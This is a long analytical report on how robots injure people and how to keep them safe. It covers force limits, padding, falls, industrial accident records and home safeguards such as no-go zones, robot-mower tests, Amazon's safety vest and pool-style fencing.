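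Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this limits the speed of the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, without a gripper or load. If it might hit a face, it has to stay below about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if it might also clamp one. If it could rule out hitting anything except an arm or torso that was free to recoil, it could move more than ten times faster. At 0.10 m/s, moving a plate three metres takes half a minute.

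The robot would also move slowly in an empty room. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most such methods assume contact is always possible, even when everyone is far away. Some researchers propose switching to speed and separation monitoring when people are at a distance. That saves time, but it makes safety depend on sensors again.

### Lighter and softer robots

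Designers can regain some of the lost speed by making the robot lighter. If the effective mass fell from 12 to 3 kilograms, the speed limit for contact with the chest would rise from 0.58 to 1.06 m/s. The limit for the face would rise less, from 0.13 to 0.18 m/s, because the head is fairly light. A light arm doesn't help if the whole robot drives into someone. At an effective mass of 30 kilograms, the limit for the chest is about 0.43 m/s.

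Motors make up much of an arm's weight, so a tendon drive puts them in the robot's torso and moves the joints with cables. A joint is back-drivable if a person can push it backwards by hand, usually because it has little gearing or friction. Gears multiply the inertia of the motor's spinning part, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. A ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000, while 10 to 1 multiplies it by only 100.

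Early work on lighter and softer drives exaggerated the danger of ordinary arms. In 2004 two groups (Bicchi and Tonietti, and Zinn and colleagues) borrowed the Head Injury Criterion from car crash testing. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger point out in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that both groups entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so the mistake made their scores about 300 times too high. The correction weakened the argument that light drives are needed to prevent severe head injuries, but light drives still help a robot stay within the force limits.

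Padding lowers the stiffness of the contact and spreads the force over a larger area. In the spring model, foam as soft as a chest would reduce the stiffness of contact with a hand or face from 75 to about 19 N per millimetre. This would double the permitted speed, to about 0.26 m/s for the face, as long as the foam didn't compress completely. A rounder shape can also raise the force needed to cause pain. In the 2024 tests by Han and colleagues, that force was 62 per cent higher at the upper arm and 22 per cent higher at the thigh for an aluminium cylinder with a 40-millimetre radius than for an aluminium edge with a 5-millimetre radius.

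A touch-sensitive skin can detect when a robot has hit something. *Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a skin made from squares of graphene-coated sponge, whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. Each square measured forces up to 5 N, far below the pain limits, and still worked well after 800 presses. But the system sent readings to the robot's computer only four times a second. In the pendulum tests by Han and colleagues, the force peaked after about 30 to 40 milliseconds on average, so a reading would often arrive after the peak. Such a skin could stop a robot from continuing to squeeze a trapped hand, but during the first impact it would help mainly because the sponge is soft.

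### Knives, hot pans and heavy loads

Force limits protect people from the robot's body much better than from the objects it holds. If a robot pushes a knife against someone's hand with 10 N, and one square millimetre of the blade touches the skin, the pressure is 1,000 N per square centimetre, about five times the clamping limit for the back of the hand. A sharp edge touches an even smaller area, which raises the pressure further, and slicing sideways does more harm. Behrens and colleagues could not study sideways forces because their squeezing device measured force in only one direction. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on a cobot's surface, but a robot that chops vegetables has to hold a knife.

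Weak motors don't make a hot pan safe either. The robot would have to keep it away from people or wait until it cooled.

Heavy objects are a problem even when they are blunt and cold. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for power and force limiting, because their inertia usually pushes the force over the limit. A full pot weighing 8 kilograms presses down with about 78 N. If the robot put it down on someone's hand, the weight alone would be more than half of the clamping limit. The robot's motors also have to be strong enough to lift the pot. Robots that estimate contact force from the effort in their joints have to subtract the weight of whatever they are carrying. An error of 2 kilograms in that weight would change the estimate by about 20 N, nearly a third of the limit for the face.

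### When the robot falls

Limiting motor force doesn't stop a dynamically stable robot from falling on someone when it loses power, because gravity does the work.

At the impact limit for the chest, the spring in the formula stores 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. If a 30-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, gravity releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 206 joules. Only part of this would reach a person, since the floor and the robot's own body would absorb some and the blow might be glancing. But less than 1 per cent would be enough to exceed the chest limit. That limit is meant to prevent even minor injury, so a fall with 130 times the energy wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, but it could cause injuries far worse than a bruise.

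A toppling robot also moves much faster than the formula permits. If the robot were a uniform rod 1.4 metres tall, its top would hit the floor at about 6.4 m/s, roughly ten times the limit for a chest. A child sitting on the carpet could be hit on the head at close to that speed.

Making the robot smaller helps, but not enough. A 15-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.4 metres still releases about 59 joules. Engineers can program a robot to crouch or sit down when something goes wrong, which shortens the drop, but this requires working motors and software. A wide, heavy base on wheels can stay upright with the power off, but it can't climb ordinary stairs, and its weight makes it more dangerous if it drives into someone.

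## What do injury records show about guarded and shared workspaces?

To learn how robots hurt people, researchers depend on records kept by employers, insurers and governments, but most of these record systems have no category for robots. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, from the US government's workplace safety research institute (NIOSH), describes this problem in the United States. Without a standard code for robot injuries, researchers search short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and then read the results one by one.

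### Deaths and severe injuries in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years in the national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Thirty-four deaths involved stationary robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim.

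At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The description gives the type of maintenance for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of those 17 the job was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

These figures are minimums, because Layne could count only what the descriptions mentioned. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 descriptions from the first half of the period and in 16 of the 22 from the second half, when the census allowed longer descriptions. Ten of the 41 mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain, but the other 31 workplaces may have had one too.

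Even the total depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH had earlier found 61 deaths in the same census for 1992–2015, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). That is about 50% more than the later count of 41, which covered a longer period. Layne thinks the later count may be too low because the search left out words such as "manipulator".

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied mostly nonfatal injuries using the reports that employers send to OSHA after severe accidents. They found 77 robot accidents in 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries in 54 of these accidents, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27 injuries in the other 23, mainly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single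 hand or foot. A home robot with arms on a wheeled base could cause both kinds of injury, and a bumper at adult shin height is level with a crawling baby's head.

### Ohio's compensation claims

Minor injuries rarely appear in either of those federal databases, but they do lead to insurance claims. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Ohio's state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076, the largest collection of robot injury claims so far.

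Most of the injuries were minor. In 85 per cent of the claims, the insurer paid only for medical treatment and the worker missed no more than a week of work. The median claim cost $532. One claim was for a death, and six workers could never work again. Those six workers' claims made up about half of the total cost.

Many of the 1,076 claims had little to do with a robot hitting anyone. A fifth were for strains, for example from loading parts into a cell all day, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 623 claims, or 58 per cent. In 301 of those, something struck the worker, in 144 the worker was caught or crushed, and in 165 the worker bumped into something. The reviewers judged that the robot had no power in 202 of all the claims. A heavy home robot parked in a hallway could also hurt people while switched off.

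### A trained worker inside the rails

Counts like these show little about how people get past a barrier. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes one early case in detail, an accident at a Michigan die-casting company in July 1984. The investigators visited the plant for NIOSH about a month later.

A hydraulic robot took hot castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank to cool and put them into a trimming press, once a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate separated the robot from the workers. The rails left gaps of 81 centimetres beside the casting machine and 48 centimetres beside the press. Inside the rails, the company had installed a steel "safety pole" to block the arm if it moved erratically.

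The operator was 34, had 15 years of experience in die casting, and had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course three weeks earlier. The course covered the rule against entering while the robot was running, and colleagues who had seen him inside had also warned him. On the day of the accident he went in anyway, either over or through the rails or by one of the gaps. Nobody saw him enter, but he had an air hose with him, so he was probably clearing scrap metal off the floor.

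The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The rescuers could not free him with the robot's handheld control unit and had to fetch one from another robot. He died five days later. X-rays showed no broken bones, and the cause of death was brain damage after his heart and breathing had stopped.

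The layout contributed a great deal to the man's death. The gaps in the rail were wide enough to walk through, and a safety device had created the fatal pinch point. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the main cause may have been his own behaviour, but that seems too narrow. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), from the US public health agency CDC, adds that the rail was probably better at stopping people who wandered in by accident than people who meant to enter. The company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

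A better fence or a safe way to clear the floor might have kept him out. Once he was inside, only the robot could have prevented the injury, by reversing when it met resistance. One American manufacturer had already developed a system that did this.

CDC mistakenly believed this was the first documented robot death in the country. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) notes that a robot had killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in 1979.

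### Why people go in

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan case with four earlier deaths in Japan. One repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. The third restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and the fourth was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it. All five men had experience with robots and had gone in to deal with a problem. In every case, the robot hit the man from behind and pushed him against other equipment.

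Rule-breaking was less common than deaths like these suggest. CDC cites two early surveys of non-fatal robot injuries, in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11 per cent of the injuries in Japan and 5 per cent in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share happened while people were programming or repairing the robot. A higher fence does little to protect technicians who have to work inside it.

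Later studies also found that people got hurt when something interrupted the robot's normal work. For *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected 369 Korean accidents from 2009–2019, using labour ministry statistics and investigation reports. Robots trapped or crushed the worker in 191 of them and collided with the worker in 134. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31 per cent), followed by the head and face (24 per cent). In *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, Umbreit (2019) analysed 52 severe accidents at robot installations in Germany for an insurer of the wood and metal trades.

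| Records | Accidents | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 41 | Maintenance in at least 59% |
| Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 369 | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |
| Severe German accidents (Umbreit) | 52 | Production or faults 77%, maintenance or cleaning 10%, trial runs or assembly 9%, set-up and other 4% |

The German and American figures may classify the same accident differently, which could explain why they appear to conflict on maintenance. Layne counts clearing a jam as maintenance. Lee and colleagues count pulling out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot as operation, and Umbreit groups faults with production. Lee and colleagues also say the accidents during operation involved abnormal jobs, such as removing debris, checking products or dealing with an emergency.

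They blame unsafe behaviour for 237 of the 369 accidents and unsafe conditions, including malfunctions and breakdowns, for the other 132. In 148 of the 237, the worker had entered a dangerous place or reached for a dangerous part. They trace the unsafe behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. The label "unsafe behaviour" needs some caution because an investigator chooses it afterwards. If a worker reaches in to avoid stopping the line and losing production time, one investigator might blame the worker and another might blame the way the company organised the job.

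Some accidents happen when a robot restarts with someone still in the cell. In September 2026, a palletising robot at a Korean food factory developed a fault during a test. Staff stopped it, fixed the problem and told everyone to leave. According to Seol's iNews24 report, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동* (2026), they then restarted it without noticing that a contractor was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. The police were still investigating when the report appeared.

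An interlock doesn't protect a worker who is inside with the door closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces a US report from 2019 about a worker who went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. The arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots and watched two cycles to check the repair. During the third cycle, the employee moved within reach of one robot, which struck and killed them.

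### Caged and uncaged robots

The Ohio study is the only one of these that sorts injuries by whether the robot was caged. Suresh and colleagues counted 336 claims involving uncaged robots and 150 involving caged ones. These counts don't show that cages prevent more than half of injuries.

The records are hard to interpret partly because each claim came with only one to three sentences of description. For 590 of the 1,076 claims, the reviewers could not tell whether there was a cage. If all 590 robots had cages, caged claims would outnumber uncaged ones 740 to 336. If none did, uncaged claims would outnumber caged ones 926 to 150.

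Even perfect descriptions would leave out how much time people spent near each kind of robot. A fair comparison needs a rate:

injury rate = number of injuries / hours of exposure

Nobody recorded how many hours Ohio's workers spent near caged and uncaged robots, so the injury claims can't show which kind had the higher injury rate. If workers had spent 50 million hours near each kind, the known claims, taken at face value, would mean 3.0 injuries per million hours near caged robots and 6.7 near uncaged ones. If they had spent 30 million hours near caged robots and 100 million near uncaged ones, the rates would be 5.0 and 3.4, and the uncaged robots would look safer. Both sets of hours are invented. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate claims per worker, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies.

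Injury rates per hour would not be enough to compare the safety of guarded and shared workspaces, because factories tend to put their fastest and strongest robots behind fences. A fair study would have to compare similar robots doing similar jobs, and also compare how serious the injuries were.

A few records include some measure of exposure. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. For robotic surgery, Winfield and colleagues cite a review of reports to US regulators that found 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures between 2000 and 2013. That is about one reported injury per 1,260 procedures. Factories have no comparable count of how often someone walks past a robot.

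### Cobots

Suresh and colleagues labelled three-quarters of the Ohio claims, 815 in all, "collaborative". They applied the label to shared work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, whether or not the robot limited its force, so the total is not evidence that cobots cause most robot injuries. They classed only 34 claims as involving autonomous or automatic robots and could not classify the rest.

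Few of the 815 claims, which go back to 2001, are likely to involve force-limited cobots. Only about 3 per cent of installed robots were cobots in 2015, according to *Taking control*, a report on robots and risk. An expert interviewed for that report said there were still too few cobots to produce accident statistics.

Cobots have since become more common. In a 2024 survey of European working conditions, 10 per cent of respondents in industry said their workplace used them, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. EU-OSHA lists ways cobots could injure people, including collisions, crushing and sharp tools, but gives no accident counts. None of the American, Korean or German datasets separates force-limited cobots from other robots. There is therefore no good evidence on how often cobots injure people or whether they do so less often than fenced robots.

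Few cobot injuries may be recorded because force limits work and harmless bumps don't lead to claims, or because clerks write "robot" for every kind of arm. EU-OSHA also points out that most cobots work beside people without sharing a task with them. Even a good safety record in factories would therefore reflect less contact than a home robot would have while helping someone cook or get dressed.

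### Fewer claims as standards spread

The same records also support a more favourable view of barriers and safety standards. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61 per cent, even though companies were installing more robots. Suresh and colleagues partly credit safety standards, including general ones from 2006 and 2011 and guidance on collaborative applications from 2012 and 2016.

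Deaths rose only slightly, from 19 in the first 13 years of Layne's count to 22 in the next 13, while worldwide installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. The risk per robot probably fell, though the installation figures are global and the deaths are American. Robots also cause a tiny share of deaths at work. Layne's total averages fewer than two a year, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024) counted 5,283 work deaths of all kinds that year. NIOSH (2023) concludes that traditional robots have a good safety record.

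Robots may also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. ACSH's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* summarises a US study in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 12 fewer injuries of any kind per 1,000 full-time workers. The study found no effect on more severe injuries. A home robot that took over tasks involving hot ovens and stepladders might bring a similar benefit, which would not show up in a count of robot accidents.

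It is hard to say how much of Ohio's decline came from standards. Better technology probably helped, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. The number of claims would also fall if factories cut jobs or if large employers left the state scheme to insure themselves. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted factories in 2020. The standards also cover robot design, training and risk assessment as well as fences, so we can't tell from the trend what effect the fences had.

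The pattern of deaths is a better argument for barriers. Injury records don't include the accidents that fences prevent. If fences work well during normal production, most of the remaining deaths should happen when workers have a reason to go inside them, and maintenance accounts for at least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study. Layne concludes that respecting the guarded area and locking out the power during unusual jobs would be the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional robots.

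### From the factory to the home

These figures can't be used to predict how many people home robots will injure, because the victims were workers and many of the robots were far stronger than anything a family would buy. The causes of the accidents are more useful. Barriers protected people until someone had to go past them to clear a jam, clean up or make a repair. Those tasks are occasional in a factory, but a home robot works where people live, so someone nearly always has a reason to be within its reach.

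The family will also do much of the robot's routine maintenance, such as pulling a sock out of its wheels or wiping its cameras. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. That worker had an employer who was responsible for safe procedures. A parent with a stuck robot is unlikely to have a padlock to keep its power switch off, and a child may reach in before the parent does.

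Barriers could still help at home when people have no reason to enter the room where the robot is working. A robot might clean the kitchen at night behind an interlocked door. But if someone came in for a glass of water and the door closed again, the robot would need a way to detect whether that person was still inside, which a door switch cannot do.

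## Can a home and the people in it be equipped like a workplace?

Families who own a robot vacuum cleaner or lawnmower often constrain its environment already, by marking forbidden zones on a map in a phone app or laying a wire around the lawn. These methods keep the robot out of certain places, but a factory fence also keeps people out of the robot's work area, which is much harder to do at home.

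### Virtual walls and forbidden zones

The simplest barriers sit on the floor. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) describes a magnetic strip that the robot will not cross and a beacon that emits an infrared beam as a "virtual wall", both of which owners can buy. Neither relies on a map, so both should still work when the robot has lost track of its position. But they clutter the floor and suit only certain sizes and shapes of zone, and someone has to put them back after rearranging the room.

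Many newer robots build a map as they drive, and the owner draws forbidden zones on it. The map is a grid whose cells are free, occupied or unknown. Drawing a zone marks its cells as occupied, so the robot plans its route around an empty patch of floor as if it were a wall. In the version Sprute and colleagues use, the owner provides a line or outline and one point that shows which side to block. They suggest a later version could mark an area as partly blocked, so the robot would cross it only when necessary.

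Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall*, a vacuum maker's instructions, recommends rectangular zones around pet bowls, carpets and clutter, and virtual walls in front of stairs. Owners can draw these on a map without tools, but they find it hard to match a point on the map to a spot on the floor. According to Sprute and colleagues, the zones people draw often differ a lot from the ones they meant. In their alternative, the owner traces the border on the floor with a laser pointer while cameras on the robot and in the room follow the spot.

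A zone also stays where the owner drew it, so if someone carries a portable heater from the bedroom to the living room, the zone still covers the bedroom. And any zone on a map fails if the robot stops using that map. In *Tapo RV30 Max Plus refuses to follow "no-go zones and virtual walls"*, a support forum thread from 2026, an owner complains that when the back door is open, the vacuum drives out, makes a new map and cleans the porch instead of the office. One complaint can't show how common this is.

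Floor zones don't work well for a robot with arms. Sprute and colleagues designed theirs for robots that only drive around. A zone in front of the stove would keep the base of a robot with arms away, but an arm could still reach over the line, so the maker would have to widen the zone by the arm's length or draw it in three dimensions. A robot that may not reach the stove also can't cook. And a zone restricts only the robot, so a toddler can still walk out of a nursery that the robot may not enter.

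### Closed doors and empty hours

A family can separate itself from the robot by closing a door or by letting it work only when everyone is out. Both methods cost little and still work after someone moves the furniture. They fail when people change their plans, for example when a child comes home early from school, so the robot would still need to detect an arrival and stop.

A robot can do many chores while everyone is out, such as folding laundry or mopping, but it can't help someone get dressed then. Some homes are hardly ever empty, and a frail person who rarely goes out may want a robot more than anyone. An empty house also makes task hazards worse, because nobody is there to smell smoke if the robot leaves a cloth on the hob.

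### Sensors in the room

Fixed sensors could protect people without requiring them to do anything. The sensors would detect guests and babies as well as the owner, and a simple rule could stop the robot whenever someone came closer than the required separation distance.

It is difficult to cover a whole home with cameras. Sprute and colleagues describe an earlier system that used several overhead cameras to show the room on a tablet, where the user could draw forbidden areas. It needed a full view of the room and could not handle furniture that blocked part of the view. They rejected this approach for homes because privacy concerns usually keep people from covering the whole home with cameras. Their own system uses a few fixed cameras and fills some of the gaps with the robot's camera, which can see under a table.

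That compromise works for drawing a zone, where a gap in the view only makes the job harder, but with a safety stop, a gap could hide a crawling child. A professional would probably have to install the sensors and check that they cover everywhere the robot might hurt someone. The family would need to repeat the check after putting up a tall bookcase or moving the sofa. If the robot's own camera filled the gaps, safety would again depend partly on the robot's perception.

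### Homes designed for robots

An architect could design some of these measures into a new home. The robot might have its own laundry room with a self-closing door, and the kitchen might have a work area behind an interlocked gate. The robot could use markers on the floor to work out where it is, as some of Amazon's warehouse robots do. A builder can add these features fairly easily before the walls go up, but adding them to an existing home means renovating, and a tenant would need the landlord's permission.

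ISO's robotics committee has a working group called "Infrastructure for robot applications", so there may eventually be standards for buildings that robots use. But many features that would make a robot's work easier, such as level floors and wide passages, would not separate it from people. Separation would require a room or work area for the robot alone, which the family could not use while the robot was working.

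### Robot mowers as a test case

Robot mowers show how far these methods work for a home machine with a dangerous tool. The international safety standard for these mowers, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), defines them as unattended machines that operate automatically. Traditionally, the owner lays a wire along the edge of the lawn, and its signal makes the mower turn round there. According to *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024), laying the wire is usually the hardest part of setup, and owners who want neat edges have to adjust it now and then.

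The wire keeps the mower on the lawn but doesn't keep people off it, so their safety depends on the mower itself. A cover surrounds the blades, one sensor detects when the mower touches a person or an obstacle, and another detects when someone lifts it. Experts have disagreed about how sensitive the sensors should be. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) notes that the British committee voted against that year's European standard because it considered the lift sensor's 60-degree operating angle excessive.

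The European rules took children into account only gradually. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018) added a test with an artificial child's foot. In the current version of the test, the tester pushes the foot under the edge of a stationary mower with up to 20 newtons of force, about the weight of 2 kilograms, and the foot must not reach the path of the blades. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020) added an artificial foot modelled on a kneeling child's, which testers use while the mower runs in automatic mode. Countries could keep conflicting older standards until September 2022.

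Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, has repeatedly run its own tests with dummy limbs. The Star (2018) reported the first results in the table below, and Jungfer (2022), in *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*, reported the second. The 2022 test used a wooden stick 4 centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long as the arm.

| Year | Results with children's dummy limbs |
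|---|---|
| 2018 | All eight mowers detected a standing child, but two drove over a crawling child's feet |
| 2022 | No mower injured the child's foot, but almost all of them cut the child's arm |
| 2024 | Seven of eight mowers met the European standard for children's feet, but none earned a "good" overall rating |

The table shows that a mower can be safe for the body part and posture used in one test but dangerous for a different body part or posture. The models and criteria changed between tests, so there is no clear trend. In 2024 Stiftung Warentest applied stricter criteria for children's arms and feet than the standard's, and marked down every model.

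Small animals are at risk too. Jungfer summarises research by Sophie Lund Rasmussen of Oxford University, who found that mowers often seriously injure or kill young hedgehogs. Larger ones are safer because they often don't fit under the mower. Rasmussen advises owners not to run mowers at dusk or at night, when hedgehogs are active. But children are least likely to be on the lawn at those hours, so a schedule that protects children can endanger hedgehogs.

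Manufacturers are now replacing the wire. None of the nine models covered in Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* needed one. These mowers navigate by satellite signals, cameras, laser scanners or a combination of them, and the owner marks the lawn and any forbidden areas in an app. Tall trees can block the satellite signal, and mowers that navigate by camera may do worse at night. The robotic mowers cost from about $800 to more than $2,500, while many good battery-powered push mowers cost $400 to $800.

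The new methods don't always find the edge of the lawn. In the 2024 test, two camera mowers had trouble when the border around the grass was too narrow, according to Jungfer. One kept heading onto the neighbour's lawn, and probably only the fence stopped it. *Robot mower tested* (2025), from selbst ist der Mann, reports that one of eight mowers from the following year failed because of safety problems.

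The change fits Floridi's observation that more capable machines need less enveloping, but it removed only the part of the envelope that kept the mower on the lawn. The parts that protect people from its blades remain. Mowers still have blade covers and sensors that stop the blades, and Consumer Reports still recommends keeping children off the lawn during mowing, even though every model it recommends has top marks for safety. Which?, a British consumer organisation, accepts that owners can't always keep people and pets away, so its testers put a dummy foot in a trainer in the mower's path to see whether the blades stop.

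A general-purpose robot would be harder to test this way. A tester can probe every gap around a mower's blades because they are always under the same cover, but the knives and scissors that a home robot picks up have no cover.

### Radio tags and Amazon's vest

Employers can also give workers radio tags to wear. When a tag comes close to a machine, a receiver on the machine sounds an alarm, slows the machine or stops it. Investigators in Washington State advised employers to consider such proximity warnings after demolition robots injured two workers, according to *NIOSH*, a Claims Journal article on new robot hazards.

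A tag can help when a machine's own sensors fail. Claims Journal also describes a 2015 death at a bottled-water plant, where a strip of plastic was interfering with the sensors of a driverless forklift. A worker who had not cut the power reached under the raised forks to remove the plastic. The forklift restarted, and the forks came down and crushed him. A tag that kept the machine still while he was beside it might have saved him.

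Amazon's vest is for workers who enter areas where robots carry shelves of goods, for example to repair a robot or pick up a fallen item. Before the vest, workers had to mark the floor squares where they would work so that the software could send robots around them. TechCrunch reported that Amazon had introduced the vest at more than 25 sites in about a year and recorded over a million activations.

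Dietz, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Techniques for managing device interactions in a workspace*, an Amazon patent, describe how such a vest can work:

1. The worker switches on the vest, which connects to the central system that manages the robots. A light, sound or vibration confirms the connection.
2. The worker activates the vest before walking onto the robot floor. It then sends a radio signal, and any robot that receives the signal slows down or stops. The vest can send two signals with different ranges, each of which triggers a different response.
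3. The vest reports to the central system over a separate channel. If the connection drops and does not return within a set time, the central system orders all the robots to stop.
4. Two transmitters in the vest take turns sending the signal, and each checks that the other is working.
5. The worker deactivates the vest after leaving, and the central system stops monitoring it.

The vest in use may differ from the patent, but Amazon describes similar behaviour. At one warehouse in California, 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vest. When a worker activates it, the robots slow down or change their route, and they stop if they get too close. The robots have their own sensors, but the vest lets them detect a person from farther away. Another Amazon patent, *Safety compliance for mobile drive units* (Stubbs, Barbehenn and colleagues, 2018), describes a central system that can stop sending robots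 work instructions when it detects a human in the area.

Amazon's later robots rely more on their own perception. Hercules, which carries shelves, uses a 3D camera to distinguish people from shelves and other robots. But Amazon keeps Hercules and the stronger Titan in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. The company doesn't make clear whether all those specialists still wear the vest.

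Proteus, a low robot that moves heavy carts, works outside the fenced areas. It uses its sensors to stop when something comes too close, and Amazon's description doesn't mention a vest. Staff called floor monitors still clear away objects and spills, and technicians take the robot apart every 13 weeks to clean its cameras and sensors. The original Proteus works near the loading docks. A new version that workers can instruct in plain language is meant for the rest of the warehouse as well, and Amazon plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*.

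### Why the vest needs the fence

The vest protects only the person wearing it, which is enough at Amazon because hardly anyone else is allowed on the robot floor. The patent's safeguards also begin only when a worker activates the vest. If the connection is lost after that, the robots stop, but if a worker leaves the vest in a locker, the central system cannot detect that someone is on the floor without one.

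A home has no such gate. Grandparents visit, and children bring friends home. A baby's tag could come off with its clothes, and a cat might lose its collar tag in the garden. Even a family that tries hard will sometimes forget. If each of four people independently wore a tag 95 per cent of the time, all four would be tagged only 81 per cent of the time.

The system could let the robot work in the kitchen only while it received signals from every family member's tag elsewhere in the house. A flat battery would then stop the robot instead of leaving someone unprotected. But the signal shows only where the tag is. If a child took off the tag and left it on a bed upstairs, the robot would keep working even if the child came into the kitchen. Visitors without tags would still be unprotected.

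### Do people use the devices they are given?

Alarms for older people offer some evidence. Many older people have a pendant with a button that calls for help after a fall, or a call bell in the room. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over the age of 90 for a year. In 141 falls, the person was alone, could not get up and had an alarm system. The person did not use the alarm in 113 of these falls (80 per cent).

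In 38 of those falls, the person lay on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of the 38 they hadn't used the alarm. The device itself generally worked, and when people did use it, help nearly always arrived sooner.

People gave various reasons for not using their pendants to call for help. One woman had taken hers off for bed and put it on the bedside table. She couldn't reach it after she fell, and she lay on the floor all night. Another person kept the pendant on the back of a chair and didn't think they needed to wear it yet. Others wore the pendant but didn't press it, because they wanted to get up by themselves or were afraid of being taken to hospital. One pendant had stopped working after a power cut.

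The 80 per cent figure does not show how often people would forget to wear a robot tag. It includes care homes, where the alarms were call bells in the room and residents did not use them in 94 per cent of falls. Among people living in the community, who mostly had personal alarms, the figure was 78 per cent, but that includes people who wore the pendant and decided not to press it. A robot tag would work without a button, so pride and fear of hospital would matter less, but people might still forget it, take it off at night or think it unnecessary.

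People with severe dementia were the most likely to lie on the floor for a long time after a fall. They might also find it hard to remember a tag or understand what it was for. Fleming and Brayne suggest automatic fall detectors for this group because nobody has to press anything, but a wearable detector works only if the person is wearing it.

More encouraging evidence comes from *Fall incidents unraveled*, which analysed videos of 26 falls by three frail older people. They used a call alarm in 14 of the falls and failed to use it in five others. In another five, someone else was already in the room. Staff answered the alarms after eight minutes on average. Three people are too few to settle the question, but the videos show that some frail people use an alarm regularly when someone is there to respond.

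### Barriers that need no daily attention

Home barriers work better when nobody has to remember to use them. *Pool fencing for preventing drowning in children*, a systematic review, found that the odds of drowning or nearly drowning were 73 per cent lower at fenced pools than at unfenced ones (95 per cent confidence interval 53 to 84 per cent). Families with fences may also watch their children more closely, which could account for some of the difference.

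A three-sided pool fence uses the house as the fourth side, so a child can walk out of the back door to the water. The odds of drowning were 83 per cent lower with a four-sided fence than with a three-sided one. The review also recommends self-latching gates, because people forget to close them.

The same design could protect children from a robot that is not in use. A cupboard with a self-latching door would keep them from climbing on the robot or pulling it over, so parents would not have to supervise them every time they walked past it. An interlocked gate across the kitchen could keep them away from the robot while it was cooking.

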